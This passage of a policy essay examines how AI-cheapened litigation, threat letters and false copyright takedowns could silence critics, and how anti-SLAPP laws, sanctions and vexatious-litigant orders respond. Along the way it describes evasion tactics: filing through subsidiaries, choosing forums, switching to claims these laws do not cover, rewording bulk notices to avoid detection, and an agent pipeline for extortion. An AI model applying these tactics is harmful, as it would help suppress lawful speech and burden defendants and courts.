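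The drawback is that nobody can be sure how a judge will weigh harm to a reputation against the value of speech. In 2023, judges in Ontario and British Columbia, which has a similar law, found in 57% of cases that the interest in speech was greater, according to Inforrm's *Canada Anti-SLAPP Report Analysis of 2023 Decisions in Ontario and British Columbia* (2024). A defendant who wins the motion normally recovers all of their costs, and one who loses normally does not have to pay the plaintiff's. But the defendant still has to fund the motion, which costs about C$100,000, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Anti-SLAPP motions often an expensive endeavour when unsuccessful*. Most awards to successful defendants were between C$100,000 and C$200,000.

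Judges seem to recognise the classic cases. In Schaufele's Ontario count, all five motions against property developers succeeded, compared with 15 of the other 47. The rest were largely defamation disputes between individuals, often over blogs or political publications, which are harder to classify.

Hilary Young, a Canadian law professor, had urged other provinces to copy Ontario's law, but she writes in *Anti-SLAPP's unintended consequences* that her research led her to question whether it was working. For *Canadian Anti-SLAPP Laws in Action* (2022), she interviewed 15 litigators in the two provinces. Most liked the laws, but they described the motions as slow, expensive and a new tool for strategic litigation. Ontario requires a hearing within 60 days of filing, a deadline she called unrealistic in an article for Canadian Lawyer. The province's Court of Appeal has called the section "poorly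 drafted and confusing" and said it has led to much litigation, in a passage quoted in McConchie Law Corporation's *Cyber Libel Updates*.

### The burden on honest plaintiffs

Any law that makes suits over speech easier to dismiss will also lead to the dismissal of some genuine complaints. Lewis and White, whose firm represents people facing damaging accusations, make this case against New York's law, which the state greatly expanded in 2020. They imagine a private individual harmed by a large media company's false story, who can prove that the company was careless. New York now requires proof of actual malice in suits over any matter of public interest, but the evidence of what the journalists knew is in the company's files, and the company's motion to dismiss usually stops the plaintiff from seeing them. The plaintiff may then lose and owe hundreds of thousands of dollars to a defendant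 that could easily have paid its own lawyers.

Powerful defendants use these laws. The Missouri House's *HB 2666*, the summary of a bill to adopt the model law, lists businesses and government bodies among those who can file a motion. In California, X Corp., which owns the social network X, used such a motion to remove six of the journalist Don Lemon's claims over a cancelled contract. A judge ordered Lemon to pay $150,000 of the company's legal fees but criticised its "stunning" overbilling, according to Daily Journal's *Judge rebukes X Corp lawyers in Don Lemon fee fight* (2025). Lemon appealed, and eight of his claims remained.

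Part of the objection is specific to New York, where the legislature raised the standard of proof for private individuals in the same law that created the early motion. A state can adopt either without the other. Judges can also allow limited discovery for good cause, which would let a plaintiff ask for a reporter's notes without questioning the whole newsroom. A plaintiff with solid evidence, as Dominion had against Fox, should be able to pass the test at the start. American judges leave about half of the suits they rule on fully intact, so these laws do not stop everyone from suing. Some honest people may still never file because they fear the fee award, and they would not appear in any count of rulings.

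The reply is weakest for plaintiffs who need evidence of the defendant's state of mind but cannot get a judge to order discovery. It would help them if judges used the discovery exception generously, or if fee awards were smaller against plaintiffs who had sued in good faith. Both changes would also help plaintiffs who only pretended to act in good faith. If AI makes suing much cheaper, judges would see more bad claims for each good one, which would strengthen the case for accepting some unfairness.

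### Twenty motions for twenty suits

None of these laws works automatically. If the property company sues twenty critics separately, each has to recognise that the law applies, find a lawyer and file a motion on time. A judge then has to read twenty sets of papers. A critic who ignores the complaint can lose by default, even in a state with a strong law.

In the earlier cost model, the outcome depends heavily on how much a winning critic can recover. As before, silencing one critic is worth $40,000 to the company, an AI-assisted suit costs it $7,000, and the most each critic would pay to keep speaking ranges evenly from nothing to $100,000. Suppose a motion costs the critic $40,000, and a critic who wins can recover $32,000 of it. A critic who loses recovers nothing and must spend another $30,000 on the rest of the case. These figures are invented, and they leave out any other penalty.

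| | Critic sure to win, company pays | Critic has an even chance, company pays | Critic sure to win, company can't pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost the critic expects to bear | $8,000 | $39,000 | $40,000 |
| Critics who give in | 8% | 39% | 40% |
| Company's gain from silence, per suit | $3,200 | $15,600 | $16,000 |
| Cost of suing | $7,000 | $7,000 | $7,000 |
| Expected fee award | $29,440 | $9,760 | $0 |
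| Net result of one suit | −$33,240 | −$1,160 | +$9,000 |
| Net result of twenty suits | −$664,800 | −$23,200 | +$180,000 |

When the law works well, a company that sues in bulk loses heavily, because it owes more for every critic who resists. With an even chance of success, roughly what the American and Canadian figures suggest, the company almost breaks even. If it has no assets, like the companies that owners can use to avoid costs orders, the suits are profitable for whoever benefits from the silence. A very rich plaintiff could find suing worthwhile even under the conditions in the first column. If silencing one critic were worth $1 million, a suit would still be worth about $44,000 after paying the expected award.

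Plaintiffs can also improve their odds by choosing where to sue. Software could check each critic's home state, the strength of its anti-SLAPP law and whether the claim qualifies for federal court, and then draft each complaint to fit. Hiring lawyers to do this for twenty minor critics would rarely have been worth the money. However, the defendant must generally have some connection to the state where the case is filed. A company couldn't sue a Californian blogger in Wisconsin merely because Wisconsin has no anti-SLAPP law, but it could sue its Wisconsin critics first.

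Whether an anti-SLAPP law applies also depends on the type of claim. California's law covers any state-law claim that arises from protected speech, whatever the plaintiff calls it, but state anti-SLAPP laws generally don't cover federal claims, such as copyright infringement. European plaintiffs are already turning from defamation to data protection and intellectual property claims, according to Blueprint for Free Speech. An AI system could easily suggest several alternatives to defamation for each article.

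Someone who receives a letter that only threatens a suit cannot file an anti-SLAPP motion, because no suit has been filed. An anti-SLAPP law may still make the letter less frightening, but only if the recipient knows about the law and believes it would work.

### What would still protect critics

The fee award remains a strong deterrent to a company with money, at least in state courts in places like California. Twenty awards of $32,000 would come to $640,000, far more than AI could save the company on drafting. A lawyer who understood this would probably advise against the campaign. Plaintiffs have the most reason to ignore the risk of a fee award if they have no assets, or if they can sue in federal court in a circuit that doesn't apply these laws.

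Critics could also make the motions cheaper. The legal argument about protected speech would be much the same in all twenty cases, so a press freedom group could write one good motion and adapt it, perhaps with AI, to what each critic had published. In the example, the company loses money on its suits once a motion costs less than $17,500, even if it never pays the awards. At $15,000, only 15% of critics would give in, and the company would lose $1,000 on each suit.

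Critics have to find one another before they can share a motion, and California already has a modest tool for this. Anyone who files or opposes an anti-SLAPP motion there must send the first page of their filing, and any resulting order, to the Judicial Council, which runs the state's court system. The council must keep a public record of these documents for at least three years. A critic's lawyer could search that record for the company's name, but would not find critics who gave in without filing a motion.

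## How courts deal with plaintiffs who file in bulk

An anti-SLAPP law takes effect only when the critic files a motion, but judges and clerks can use other powers against an abusive plaintiff without being asked, sometimes before the critic has heard of the suit. American courts developed most of these powers for individuals who repeatedly sue without a lawyer, and judges now use them against people who file with AI. If a company sued twenty critics at once, these powers would help only if courts used them before the critics had spent much on lawyers.

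### Screening before the defendant answers

When a plaintiff asks a US federal court to waive the filing fee, a federal statute requires the judge to dismiss the case if it is frivolous or states no valid claim, so the judge has a reason to read the complaint at once. In *Strege v. Minnesota Supreme Court*, Magnuson (2025) read the complaint generously, found nothing in it that could support a claim, and dismissed it.

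If a court dismisses a complaint before the defendant has to answer, the defendant may never need a lawyer. Branden Driver, who represents himself, filed three suits in a federal court in Wisconsin. In *Driver v. Super Steel*, Pepper (2026) dismissed his complaints in two of them on 29 May 2026. Driver had asked for more time to deliver the papers to the defendants, so they had probably not had to answer. But the older suit had been pending for almost a year, and he remained free to try again.

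A company would escape this kind of screening. Since *Rowland*, only human beings can have the federal fee waived, so a company always pays, and the statute does not require a judge to read its complaint early. The judge can still dismiss a plainly frivolous suit before the defendant files anything, but often nobody reads the complaint until then. State courts, which handle most libel suits, have their own rules on screening.

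Early screening also depends on what a judge can see in the complaint. Arbel compares the demand for a detailed complaint to "proof of work", the puzzle-solving that some cryptocurrencies require before they trust a participant. People who know their case is hopeless have less reason to work on it, so a detailed complaint used to be a sign of merit. AI supplies the detail without the effort, and it may invent facts that make a weak claim look plausible. ArentFox Schiff's *AI-Powered Pro Se Litigation Is Flooding Federal Courts*, a law firm's warning to its business clients, predicts that baseless cases may now survive early screening and cost more to defend. The available data do not show this yet. In Cohen-Sasson's sample, cases with AI-flagged complaints were more likely than others to end before the defendant answered. However, those plaintiffs had no lawyers, and a company's lawyer would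 probably write a complaint harder to dismiss.

When filing is cheap, a plaintiff can also afford many rejections. In the earlier example, a suit that a judge rejected at the outset might cost the property company only $1,000, for the fee and a quick draft. If judges rejected 18 of its 20 AI-assisted suits, the company would lose $18,000 on those but still gain $20,000 on the other two.

### Penalties for baseless filings

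Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a signature on each filing in US federal court. The signer vouches for the facts and the law, and also promises that the filing is not meant to harass anyone or needlessly increase the cost of the case, a promise that a SLAPP would often break.

A defendant who wants a penalty under Rule 11 must first send the plaintiff the motion and wait 21 days. If the plaintiff withdraws the claim in that time, the defendant cannot file the motion. A company could therefore sue twenty critics, drop the suit against anyone who sent such a motion, and usually pay nothing under the rule. Those critics would still have paid a lawyer to write the motion. A judge can also start the process without a motion, but may impose no more than is needed to deter a repeat of the conduct.

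Many penalties are small and take time to impose. The Volokh Conspiracy's *$2900 in Sanctions for AI Hallucinations in Filings by Self-Represented Litigant* (2025) describes a Michigan case in which Judge Hala Jarbou warned a man in August 2025 to check his citations. She had to return to his filings in November, and in December she ordered him to pay $2,900. If each of the property company's suits drew a penalty of that size, it would still be slightly below the $3,000 per suit that the example already allows for.

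An order to pay the critic's whole defence bill would be far more effective. If that bill were $50,000, the company would lose money if it had to pay in more than 26% of its suits, or just over half of the ten its critics fought. Judges do make such orders. Law360's *11th Circ. Urged To Keep Atty On The Hook For Defense Costs* concerns a lawyer who said another lawyer had targeted her with a frivolous suit. A district court agreed that the suit was baseless and ordered the plaintiff's side to pay her defence costs, but she had to defend that award on appeal.

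The opponent also tends to be the one who has to show that a filing is bad. In a Nevada civil rights case, a defendant complained in May 2025 of an "inequity in effort", because the plaintiff could produce a filing with a few clicks while everyone else had to search it for errors. *Judge Finds More Likely Uses Of AI, Denies Reconsideration* (Mealey's, 2025) reports that the judge ruled against the plaintiff's motion a day later, but by then the defendant had already written a response.

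### Banning one person from filing

A vexatious litigant order can spare both the judge and the opponent from dealing with filings, because the clerk rejects them. On 18 November 2026, a Florida appeal court made such an order against Willie Joe Jones, a disbarred lawyer with a fraud conviction. According to Hill (2026), in *Disbarred attorney 'flooded' court with AI filings, panel says*, he had filed more than 70 documents since April 2025, many generated with AI. The clerk must now reject any filing from him that isn't signed by a lawyer in good standing with the Florida Bar. The judges wrote that "abusive AI filing poses a serious threat to the orderly administration of justice". The order came about 19 months after the filings began, and it applies only to Jones in his own case.

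The same court had made a similar order in May 2026 against another person without a lawyer, according to RumbergerKirk's *Sounding Right, Being Wrong*. Judges often warn litigants first, as the Florida District Court of Appeal (2025) did with a man who had sent it several meritless and duplicate filings.

A ban in one court may also leave a plaintiff free to file in others. According to the Florida Supreme Court's *Arce v. Chief Judge Timothy D. Osterhaus*, an appeal court barred a man named Arce in September 2025 from filing without a lawyer in one family case, and that December extended the ban to anything he filed in that court. He had meanwhile been filing in the state supreme court, which imposed its own ban in 2026.

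In Minnesota, Chief Judge Patrick Schiltz was blunter with Donald Sauve, who had returned to federal court with a chatbot-assisted complaint and 50 further filings. Schiltz ordered that any more be "shredded without any additional notice", TechSpot reports. The order should spare the people Sauve had sued (his ex-wife, her lawyer and a state judge) from reading any more filings in that case. But someone at the court had already read the earlier ones, and a clerk had entered each in the public record.

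Dismissing a suit without banning the plaintiff from filing more may do little to stop a determined person. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, Judge Schiltz dismissed Menze's fourth suit over much the same issue on 10 January 2025, and Menze filed a fifth on 21 March.

These orders would hardly inconvenience a company. The Florida bans allow any filing signed by a lawyer, and a company generally needs a lawyer's signature anyway. California's vexatious litigant statute mostly counts suits that a person brought without a lawyer and lost. The usual threshold is five in seven years. If a company filed twenty suits in one week through a law firm, its critics would be deciding whether to give in before it had lost any of them.

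A judge can also spend less time on bad filings. On 7 October 2026, Justice Susan Griffin of the British Columbia Court of Appeal ruled in a civil case involving a man who had used AI to prepare his own submissions. She wrote that judges "cannot provide an unlimited audience" to people who rely on AI for irrelevant submissions, and will not always have time to explain why an argument is baseless. Mach (2026), in *Courts ‘cannot provide an unlimited audience’ to AI filings*, presents this as a warning to litigants. Spending less time on bad filings protects the judge's time better than the opponent's, because a careful lawyer will still read the submission and may not risk leaving it unanswered.

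### Fees and page limits

Higher court fees would take effect before the critic had spent anything. But Arbel calls fees a "crude lever" because they deter poor people with good claims as well as people with bad ones. Arbel points out that many poor people cannot borrow against the expected winnings from a strong case, and those who can would still owe the money if they lost.

The fee would have to rise by more than $10,000 a suit to stop the property company. Arbel cites estimates that a common dispute costs an American between $2,754 and $6,370, so a fee that high would also stop most ordinary lawsuits.

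Arbel also doubts that word limits would do much, since AI is very good at summarising. A limit might lower a critic's legal bill a little, because a lawyer can answer ten pages faster than fifty. But it would not stop someone from filing 70 short documents, and the property company needs only one concise complaint per critic. Judges who object to length tend to be patient about it. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota said the plaintiff could have amended one sprawling complaint if its only defects were length and complexity.

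### Disclosing AI or checking citations

Several Florida courts had begun requiring people to disclose whether they had used AI in a filing. In May 2026 the state's supreme court replaced these local rules with one rule that applies whether or not the filer used AI. Under the Florida Supreme Court's *In re* (2026), anyone who signs a filing, with or without a lawyer, vouches that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". Penalties range from a reprimand to dismissal of the case and payment of the other side's legal fees. The rule took effect on 15 June, and local courts may no longer require AI disclosure.

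Arbel had called disclosure "a hopeless enterprise" a year earlier. Detectors make mistakes, and once most lawyers use AI, disclosing it will be about as informative to a judge as disclosing the use of a search engine. In a Florida case from September 2026, an appeal court complained of "AI slop" in a family lawyer's motion, but the lawyer denied using AI to write court filings (Wilkins, 2026, *Judges Warn That AI-Generated Lawslop Is Getting So Bad*). A disclosure rule would also have led to an argument over who or what wrote the motion, whereas anyone can look up whether a case exists.

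Canadian tribunals are moving in the same direction. Sookman (2026) notes that British Columbia's online tribunal for small disputes has a rule against citing nonexistent cases, and that in several recent Canadian decisions the judge or tribunal refused to rely on arguments built on such cases.

Requiring accurate citations would do little to protect critics from abusive suits. The property company's lawyer could cite only real cases and still run up each critic's legal bill. Setu Kamal put his invented cases in a letter, which a rule on court filings would not cover. Newer AI tools also make fewer citation errors, so plaintiffs will find the rule easier to obey without bringing fewer suits.

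### Judges who use AI themselves

Maritza Braswell, a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, uses AI to vet court documents. She told Kim (2026), in *How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits*, that she gets through AI-drafted motions faster than those that people without lawyers write themselves, because she can follow the argument. She still has to watch for invented cases. Her experience helps balance the complaints of other judges, but defendants still have to answer bad claims, even when a judge can follow them more easily.

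Arbel wants courts to build AI into case management. It could summarise each document as it arrives, or answer a judge's questions about it, such as whether a brief mentions a particular meeting. Arbel suggests treating the software like a middling clerk and checking any answer that matters, because the software may invent facts or sound too confident.

Critics would benefit most from software that screened every new complaint on the day it arrived, including those from plaintiffs who had paid the filing fee. It could flag seemingly weak suits over published speech for a judge, who could dismiss the hopeless ones before the critic hired a lawyer. AI could also help people who are too frightened to respond. If a court used something like Worledge and colleagues' default-judgment assistant in libel cases, it might catch defective claims against defendants who don't respond.

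Screening software might also miss a sound claim because the plaintiff explained it badly, so a person would have to read the complaints it marked for dismissal. If AI makes courts faster without filtering the cases, plaintiffs may file more. Law Gazette reports that Sir Geoffrey Vos, a senior English judge, expects many more civil claims now that AI can create them free of charge, and that he proposes online dispute resolution. Online resolution could cut the cost of small disputes for both sides, but a plaintiff who wants a critic to face high costs has no reason to choose it.

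### Connecting suits under different names

Suppose the property company set up five subsidiaries, each of which sued four critics through a different lawyer. Each judge would see a plaintiff with no record of abuse. A ban on one subsidiary would leave the other four free to sue, and the company could set up a new subsidiary with a clean record.

To connect the suits, someone would have to search for what the plaintiffs had in common, such as an owner, a lawyer or whoever paid the fees. American federal courts already collect a little of this information. Plaintiffs list related cases on a cover sheet, but the court relies on them to answer honestly, and suits over different articles may not count as related. Companies must name any parent corporation, but not an individual who owns them. The federal court in New Jersey also requires parties to disclose certain outside funders. State courts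 keep separate records, so searching across them is slow.

A filing service like JustClaim knows which account prepared a claim and which card paid for it, so a court could ask such services to attach an account number to everything they file. The court could then easily spot twenty claims from one account, though the organiser could avoid detection by opening more accounts.

A program that searches for coordinated filings would also flag innocent groups. It would very likely have flagged the immigration applicants in Vermont, who had real grievances. Having one judge look at the matched suits together would therefore be safer than rejecting them because they matched. A critic sued by many plaintiffs can point this out to the judge, but if the suits target twenty critics who have never met, someone else would have to notice the pattern.

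### The right to sue and the sham exception

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects the right to petition the government, and the Supreme Court treats a lawsuit as a form of petition. Under the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, people are generally not liable for suing someone, even if they did it to hurt a rival. Judges can still dismiss a bad suit or use Rule 11 to penalise whoever filed it. But the doctrine can stop a critic from suing the plaintiff for damages, and it would limit a legislature's power to outlaw bulk litigation.

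The protection does not cover sham litigation. Since a 1993 Supreme Court ruling, courts have usually applied a two-step test to a single suit. They first ask whether the suit is "so baseless that no reasonable litigant could realistically expect to secure favorable relief" (quoted in Ninth Circuit, 2025). They consider whether the plaintiff had an improper motive only if the suit is that baseless. A company that sued to silence a critic would therefore keep its protection if its claim had some merit.

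Some federal courts apply a looser test to a series of suits. The Ninth Circuit asks whether they form a "pattern or practice of successive filings undertaken essentially for purposes of harassment", according to Daily Journal's *9th Circuit reaffirms expansive First Amendment petition rights in real estate lawsuit*. The First and Seventh Circuits use the two-step test for every case. Under the series test, the plaintiff's other suits count as evidence, so a critic could still win even if the suit against them was arguable.

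The series test fits automated filing well. CEQA Developments quotes a version that applies to "a policy of starting legal proceedings without regard to the merits". A program that sued everyone who gave a clinic one star would be following such a policy. If someone had written that policy into the software's instructions, a court would not have to guess at it.

However, those who sue a bulk filer rarely meet the test. It comes from a 1994 case about 29 lawsuits and similar proceedings brought by unions, which escaped liability because they had won 15 of them. In *Relevant Group, LLC v. Nourmand* (Smith, 2024), a hotel owner had used environmental law against a rival's projects, and the rival accused him of extorting money through the courts. Nagle notes in *Alleged CEQA Abuse not Actionable under RICO Says Ninth Circuit* that the facts suggested an improper purpose. But four suits were too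 few for the series test, so the claim failed. The Ninth Circuit (2024) again refused to apply the test that December. In January 2025 it rejected a claim that unions had brought a sham series by challenging eight development projects over eleven years.

The court has never fixed a minimum number, so nobody knows whether twenty suits would be enough. According to Severson & Werson, courts count only whole lawsuits or administrative proceedings, not the motions within them. Seventy filings in one case therefore count as a single proceeding, as does one complaint against twenty reviewers.

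A company that used AI carefully could stay within these limits. If its software picked out only critics who had made small factual mistakes, the company might win half its cases, as the unions did. Suits that end because the critic deletes an article might not count as losses. Instructions to the software that would prove a policy of harassment may also be hard to get. Kim reports that courts disagree about whether people must hand over their conversations with chatbots. In early 2026 a federal court in Michigan protected the ChatGPT conversations of a woman preparing her own case, while one in New York refused to protect documents that a criminal defendant had generated with Claude.

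In a patent dispute described by ip fray, a federal judge in California held that the right to petition also covers funding someone else's lawsuit. Under that ruling, a person who paid for a hundred strangers to sue a reporter would be liable only if the suits were a sham. The Ninth Circuit also applied the single-suit test to the threats of litigation in its 2025 case, so a critic seeking damages over a threatening letter would probably have to meet the same test.

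A critic who could prove that a lawsuit was a sham would still need a legal claim to bring. Most sham-litigation cases involve antitrust or racketeering law, which fits business rivals better than bloggers. The critic would also have to file a second lawsuit to recover the costs of the first.

### Whom tighter rules would shut out

Poor Americans get little or no legal aid for 92% of their significant civil legal problems, according to figures that Arbel cites, and there is one legal aid lawyer for every 15,625 people who qualify. AI gives some of them a first chance to bring a claim. Arbel fears that courts will respond to the new claims as they have to earlier surges, by making claims harder to bring or to win. People would then have more access to court but fewer rights there. Arbel notes that people without lawyers were hurt most when the Supreme Court began to demand more detailed complaints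 in the late 2000s.

Georgetown Law similarly suggests that the recent figures may show AI helping people reach court, though Shah and Levy's paper presented them differently. Braswell told Kim that when she asks people why they want a piece of evidence, those who used to mumble now answer confidently after rehearsing with a chatbot.

Tighter rules would hurt some critics too. The man who had to pay $2,900 in Michigan was a defendant. A blogger who could not afford a lawyer might use AI to answer a libel suit. The blogger would face the same penalties for a false citation as the company that sued, though the company's lawyer would be much more likely to catch the mistake.

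Some judges and lawyers think the danger to the courts is serious enough to justify restrictions. Schiltz has called the surge in AI-assisted filings "an existential threat to the federal courts", according to ArentFox Schiff. Campbell Law Observer's *AI's Threat to Judicial Economy* argues for restraining the use of AI in law because courts lack the capacity to handle what it produces. Judge Michael Scudder of the Seventh Circuit, by contrast, sees "great promise" in AI for access to justice. In *A flood at the courthouse door, part three* (2026), Seyedin-Noor, who runs a litigation firm, calls for both investment in the courts and safeguards.

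More money would help both groups, but Arbel doubts it will come. Moving America's entire $2.7 billion legal aid budget to the federal courts would raise the courts' funding by only about 30%, and poor people would lose their lawyers.

Rule-makers have focused on accuracy. The Florida rule covers citations, and a draft federal rule that a judicial committee published in 2025 covers the reliability of machine-generated evidence. Neither would limit how many critics a company could sue.

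A narrower rule could apply only to plaintiffs who sue often and can afford to pay. A company that had already sued four people over published statements in a year might have to deposit money towards the next defendant's legal costs before that defendant had to answer. The rule would not affect someone suing once over an eviction or unpaid wages. The property company would have to pay a deposit in sixteen of its twenty suits, but it could avoid this by filing four suits through each of five subsidiaries.

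## Legal pressure outside the courts

Making repeat plaintiffs pay a deposit would not affect people who pressure critics without suing them. They can threaten a suit by letter, tell a website that an article infringes their copyright, complain to the critic's professional body or demand records from the critic's employer. They don't have to persuade a judge, and most of these steps require little more than the time it takes to write them. The fifth premise, that present safeguards fail at high volume, is easier to test here than in court, because copyright owners automated their notices more than a decade ago.

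### One court order and many letters

In November 2023 a Reuters investigation reported that Appin, an Indian company that had started out in training, had grown into a hack-for-hire business that stole secrets from executives and politicians around the world. Representatives of Appin's founders denied this and said that others had misused the company's name, according to MuckRock's *The Association of Appin Training Centers is waging a global censorship campaign*.

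The Association of Appin Training Centers sued, and on 4 December a Delhi court ordered Reuters to take the article down while the case continued. The court had not yet considered Reuters' evidence, and the order applied only to Reuters and Google. The association then wrote to other publishers as if the order bound them too. It told Techdirt, an American technology news site, that repeating part of the Reuters article had made the site liable for contempt of court in India. EFF, which represented Techdirt and the document host MuckRock, replied that the order covered neither of them and that, under the US SPEECH Act, American courts would not enforce an order that conflicted with the First Amendment. Techdirt never heard from the association again, according to *Lawmakers Ask Lutnick To Blacklist Appin* (Masnick, 2026).

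Many others gave in. EFF counted more than 20 articles about the Reuters story or its removal that publishers had taken down. Lawfare, an American national security site, blacked out much of its own article. In *The Indian cyber-security giant silencing media outlets worldwide*, the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders (RSF) found that since 2022 at least 15 outlets had changed or withdrawn work after demands or lawsuits from the association or from Appin's co-founder, Rajat Khare. Five outlets had faced legal proceedings. At least six outlets and other organisations, including The New Yorker, had refused to comply. One of them, the Swiss site Gotham City, had already replaced Khare's name with "X.X." because his lawyers had warned that they would sue if it named him.

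Khare's lawyer told RSF that his client had no links with the association and had taken legitimate action against false accusations. Columbia Journalism Review reports that references to Khare also disappeared from a joint investigation by the Sunday Times and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism. RSF may have missed other outlets that gave in without saying so publicly.

The Delhi court lifted its order in October 2024, and Reuters (2024) put the article back online. The court had questioned why an association formed in 2022 was suing over events from years earlier. But Masnick found Lawfare's article still redacted in September 2026, almost two years after the court lifted the order that the association had cited.

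Some recipients of these letters were sued. In September 2026, three members of Congress listed ongoing lawsuits against Google, Meta, Microsoft and The New Yorker in a letter published by Senator Wyden's office (2026). They asked the Commerce Department to cut off Appin's successor companies from American technology. Masnick points out that this would not stop anyone from suing in countries with weaker speech protections.

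Nothing in these reports suggests that AI wrote the demands. But RSF found a series of flattering articles about Khare from accounts with AI-generated photographs, and one of the writers admitted using ChatGPT. Khare said through his lawyer that he knew nothing about them.

### Why a threat alone can be enough

The recipient of a letter has to guess whether a suit will follow. Write *b* for the recipient's estimate of that chance. Using the earlier symbols for the cost of a defence, the share of it that the critic can recover and the value of continuing to speak, a critic gives in to a letter when

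*b*(1 − *r*)*d* > *W*

The property company's critics faced a defence bill of $50,000 and could recover none of it. If they think there is a 10% chance of a suit, their expected cost is $5,000, and only one in twenty gives in. But twenty letters written with AI might cost the company $100 in total, and one critic's silence is worth $40,000 to it. Somebody who values keeping a bad review up at $200 would delete it if they thought the chance of a suit was above 0.4%.

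A sender who never sues will eventually lose credibility if recipients can share their experiences. If two hundred patients knew that a clinic had written to all of them and sued nobody, most would probably ignore the letter. Appin's association avoided this problem by pointing to a real court order, which made *b* look high even to publishers the order did not cover.

AI offers another way to raise *b*. ZwillGen's *Privacy Lawsuits and Demands* (2026) describes a Californian without a lawyer who has sent businesses large numbers of nearly identical demands over tracking software on their websites. ZwillGen, a law firm that advises businesses on privacy claims, infers from the volume and sameness of the demands that he uses AI. His recent ones include a complaint that is ready to file. Such a draft used to suggest that the sender had paid a lawyer for several hours' work. One company beat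 him in arbitration because he had not shown an injury that entitled him to damages, but only after both sides had written a lot of legal argument. When another asked a court to declare him a vexatious litigant, he filed a 12-page opposition in less than 24 hours. None of the demands ZwillGen describes concerns criticism.

*Automating Extortion*, by Davis, a law student, predicts a next step for copyright claims in which one AI agent would look for possible infringers, another would pick vulnerable ones and write to them, and a third would negotiate with those who replied. The paper does not describe a working system, but current AI agents could do most of these tasks, and the same design could be used to search for critics.

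Replying to a letter can also take little time. EFF's main points would have worked for almost any American publisher that received the same demand, and a chatbot could adapt them in seconds. A recipient could also ask a chatbot whether an order against Reuters binds anyone else, but the answer might be wrong, as ChatGPT's were when Dan Neidle asked it about Setu Kamal's case references.

### How a copyright notice removes an article

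American law generally protects websites from libel claims over what their users post, so a libel threat to a host such as YouTube has limited effect in the United States. Because that protection does not cover copyright, someone who wants an article removed may have more success by claiming to own the copyright.

The procedure comes from the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998. Someone who claims to own the copyright sends the host a notice identifying the material. To stay protected from copyright damages, the host must promptly remove the material and notify the user who posted it. The user can dispute the claim with a counter-notice. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17*, the host must then restore the material after 10 to 14 business days, unless the sender of the original notice reports that it has gone to court. Even a false notice can therefore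 keep a story offline for the last two weeks of an election campaign.

Hosts have good reasons to comply with takedown notices. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) draws on confidential surveys and interviews with nearly three dozen hosts, search services and notice senders. A host that leaves up infringing material can owe as much as $150,000 per work, while one that removes lawful material risks almost nothing. Most of the hosts said they removed material when they were unsure, and four removed everything they received a notice about. One host that rejected some notices described each rejection as "betting the company". A person who lies in a notice owes only the damages that someone can prove, and hosts thought suing was rarely worth the expense.

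Users seldom send counter-notices. Only one of the services and copyright owners received more than a handful a year, and many received none. Senders must give the other side their name and address, which an anonymous blogger may be afraid to do. They also risk a copyright suit against opponents with far more money.

### When notices became almost free

Google's search service received fewer than 100 takedown requests in 2009 and 345 million in 2014, according to *The Rise of the Robo Notice*. Film and music companies had begun using software to find and report pirated copies. Small legal teams could no longer check the requests, and the safest course was to remove everything reported. The total passed five billion in 2025, according to TorrentFreak's *A DMCA “Bot War”*. One company that works for book publishers sent almost two-thirds of those requests. Google removed about 54% of the reported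 addresses and took no action on about 3%. Most of the rest were not in its index or had already been reported.

Urban and colleagues manually checked the validity of the older notices, using a random sample of 1,800 from the 108 million requests that Google's web search received over six months in 2013. About 4.2% identified the wrong material, and nearly 30% were of doubtful validity. Among requests to Google's image search, which mostly came from individuals and small businesses, 70% were doubtful. One woman had sent 53% of the image requests, all of them probably invalid, which implies that about 36% of the others were doubtful.

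A critique on a University of Akron blog argues that the "questionable" notices are much less questionable than that label suggests, and it has a point. The 30% labeled questionable includes many notices that led to pages with changing contents, where nobody could tell which item the sender meant. Sending such notices is careless, but it isn't censorship. Nearly all of the web requests targeted file-sharing sites, so few of the mistakes could have hurt a journalist. The sample is also 13 years old, and TorrentFreak credits the largest current sender with a good record.

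The study is more useful as a guide to what happens when legal demands cost almost nothing to send. Joe Karaganis, who co-wrote it, said in TorrentFreak's *28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are “Questionable”* that human senders made more mistakes than software on average, but he blamed automation for raising the volume until meaningful human review became "difficult or impossible". If one in a million of the 2025 requests had targeted honest journalism, that would have been 5,000 requests, and no team could have found them by reading.

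Hosts responded by reading selectively. Several told Urban and colleagues that they paid the most attention to notices from first-time or occasional senders, which they thought were most likely to be bad. They also looked for misspellings and clumsy wording. AI removes those errors, and a sender could try to avoid the extra scrutiny by imitating a professional agency.

### False claims to own a news story

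Some people have used copyright takedown notices to remove reporting. The sender usually copies an article onto a new website, backdates the copy and then reports the original as the copy. Shreya Tewari, a researcher at Lumen, a public archive of takedown requests, found nearly 34,000 notices that seemed to work this way, according to Techdirt's *Copyright As Censorship* (2022). Masson's *Weaponizing DMCA’s* describes a cryptocurrency critic who lost his whole blog to such claims. Press Gazette's *US copyright law has been weaponised to silence reporting around the world* reports that someone used the same method against the British newspaper Byline Times. RSF says somebody also used it against an article by the French site Intelligence Online, which has often covered Khare and Appin.

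Neidle found another set while looking into a notice in the Lumen archive. Tax Policy Associates' *The invisible campaign to censor the internet* (2024) describes 180 identically worded notices from fake companies whose apparently random names all included "Media Corporation". Whoever sent them did not need AI to send notices in bulk. But Neidle found them by searching for an odd phrase they all shared, and a language model could easily have worded each notice differently, making them harder to find this way.

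People can also pay others to file false copyright claims against critics. In the summer of 2026 YouTube removed the channel of Monitori, an investigative outlet in Georgia, after copyright claims against three of its videos, one of which showed the luxury handbags of a politician's wife. A Monitori reporter posing as a customer wrote to one of the claimants. He said he worked from India, charged $3,000 to $5,000 to have a channel terminated, and did not know who had ultimately ordered the removal of Monitori's. When she revealed who she was, he offered to withdraw his claims for $380 a video. OCCRP's *‘I terminated this channel’* (2026) reports that YouTube later restored the channel. Facebook had meanwhile removed Monitori's page over another false claim, and restored it after Monitori objected.

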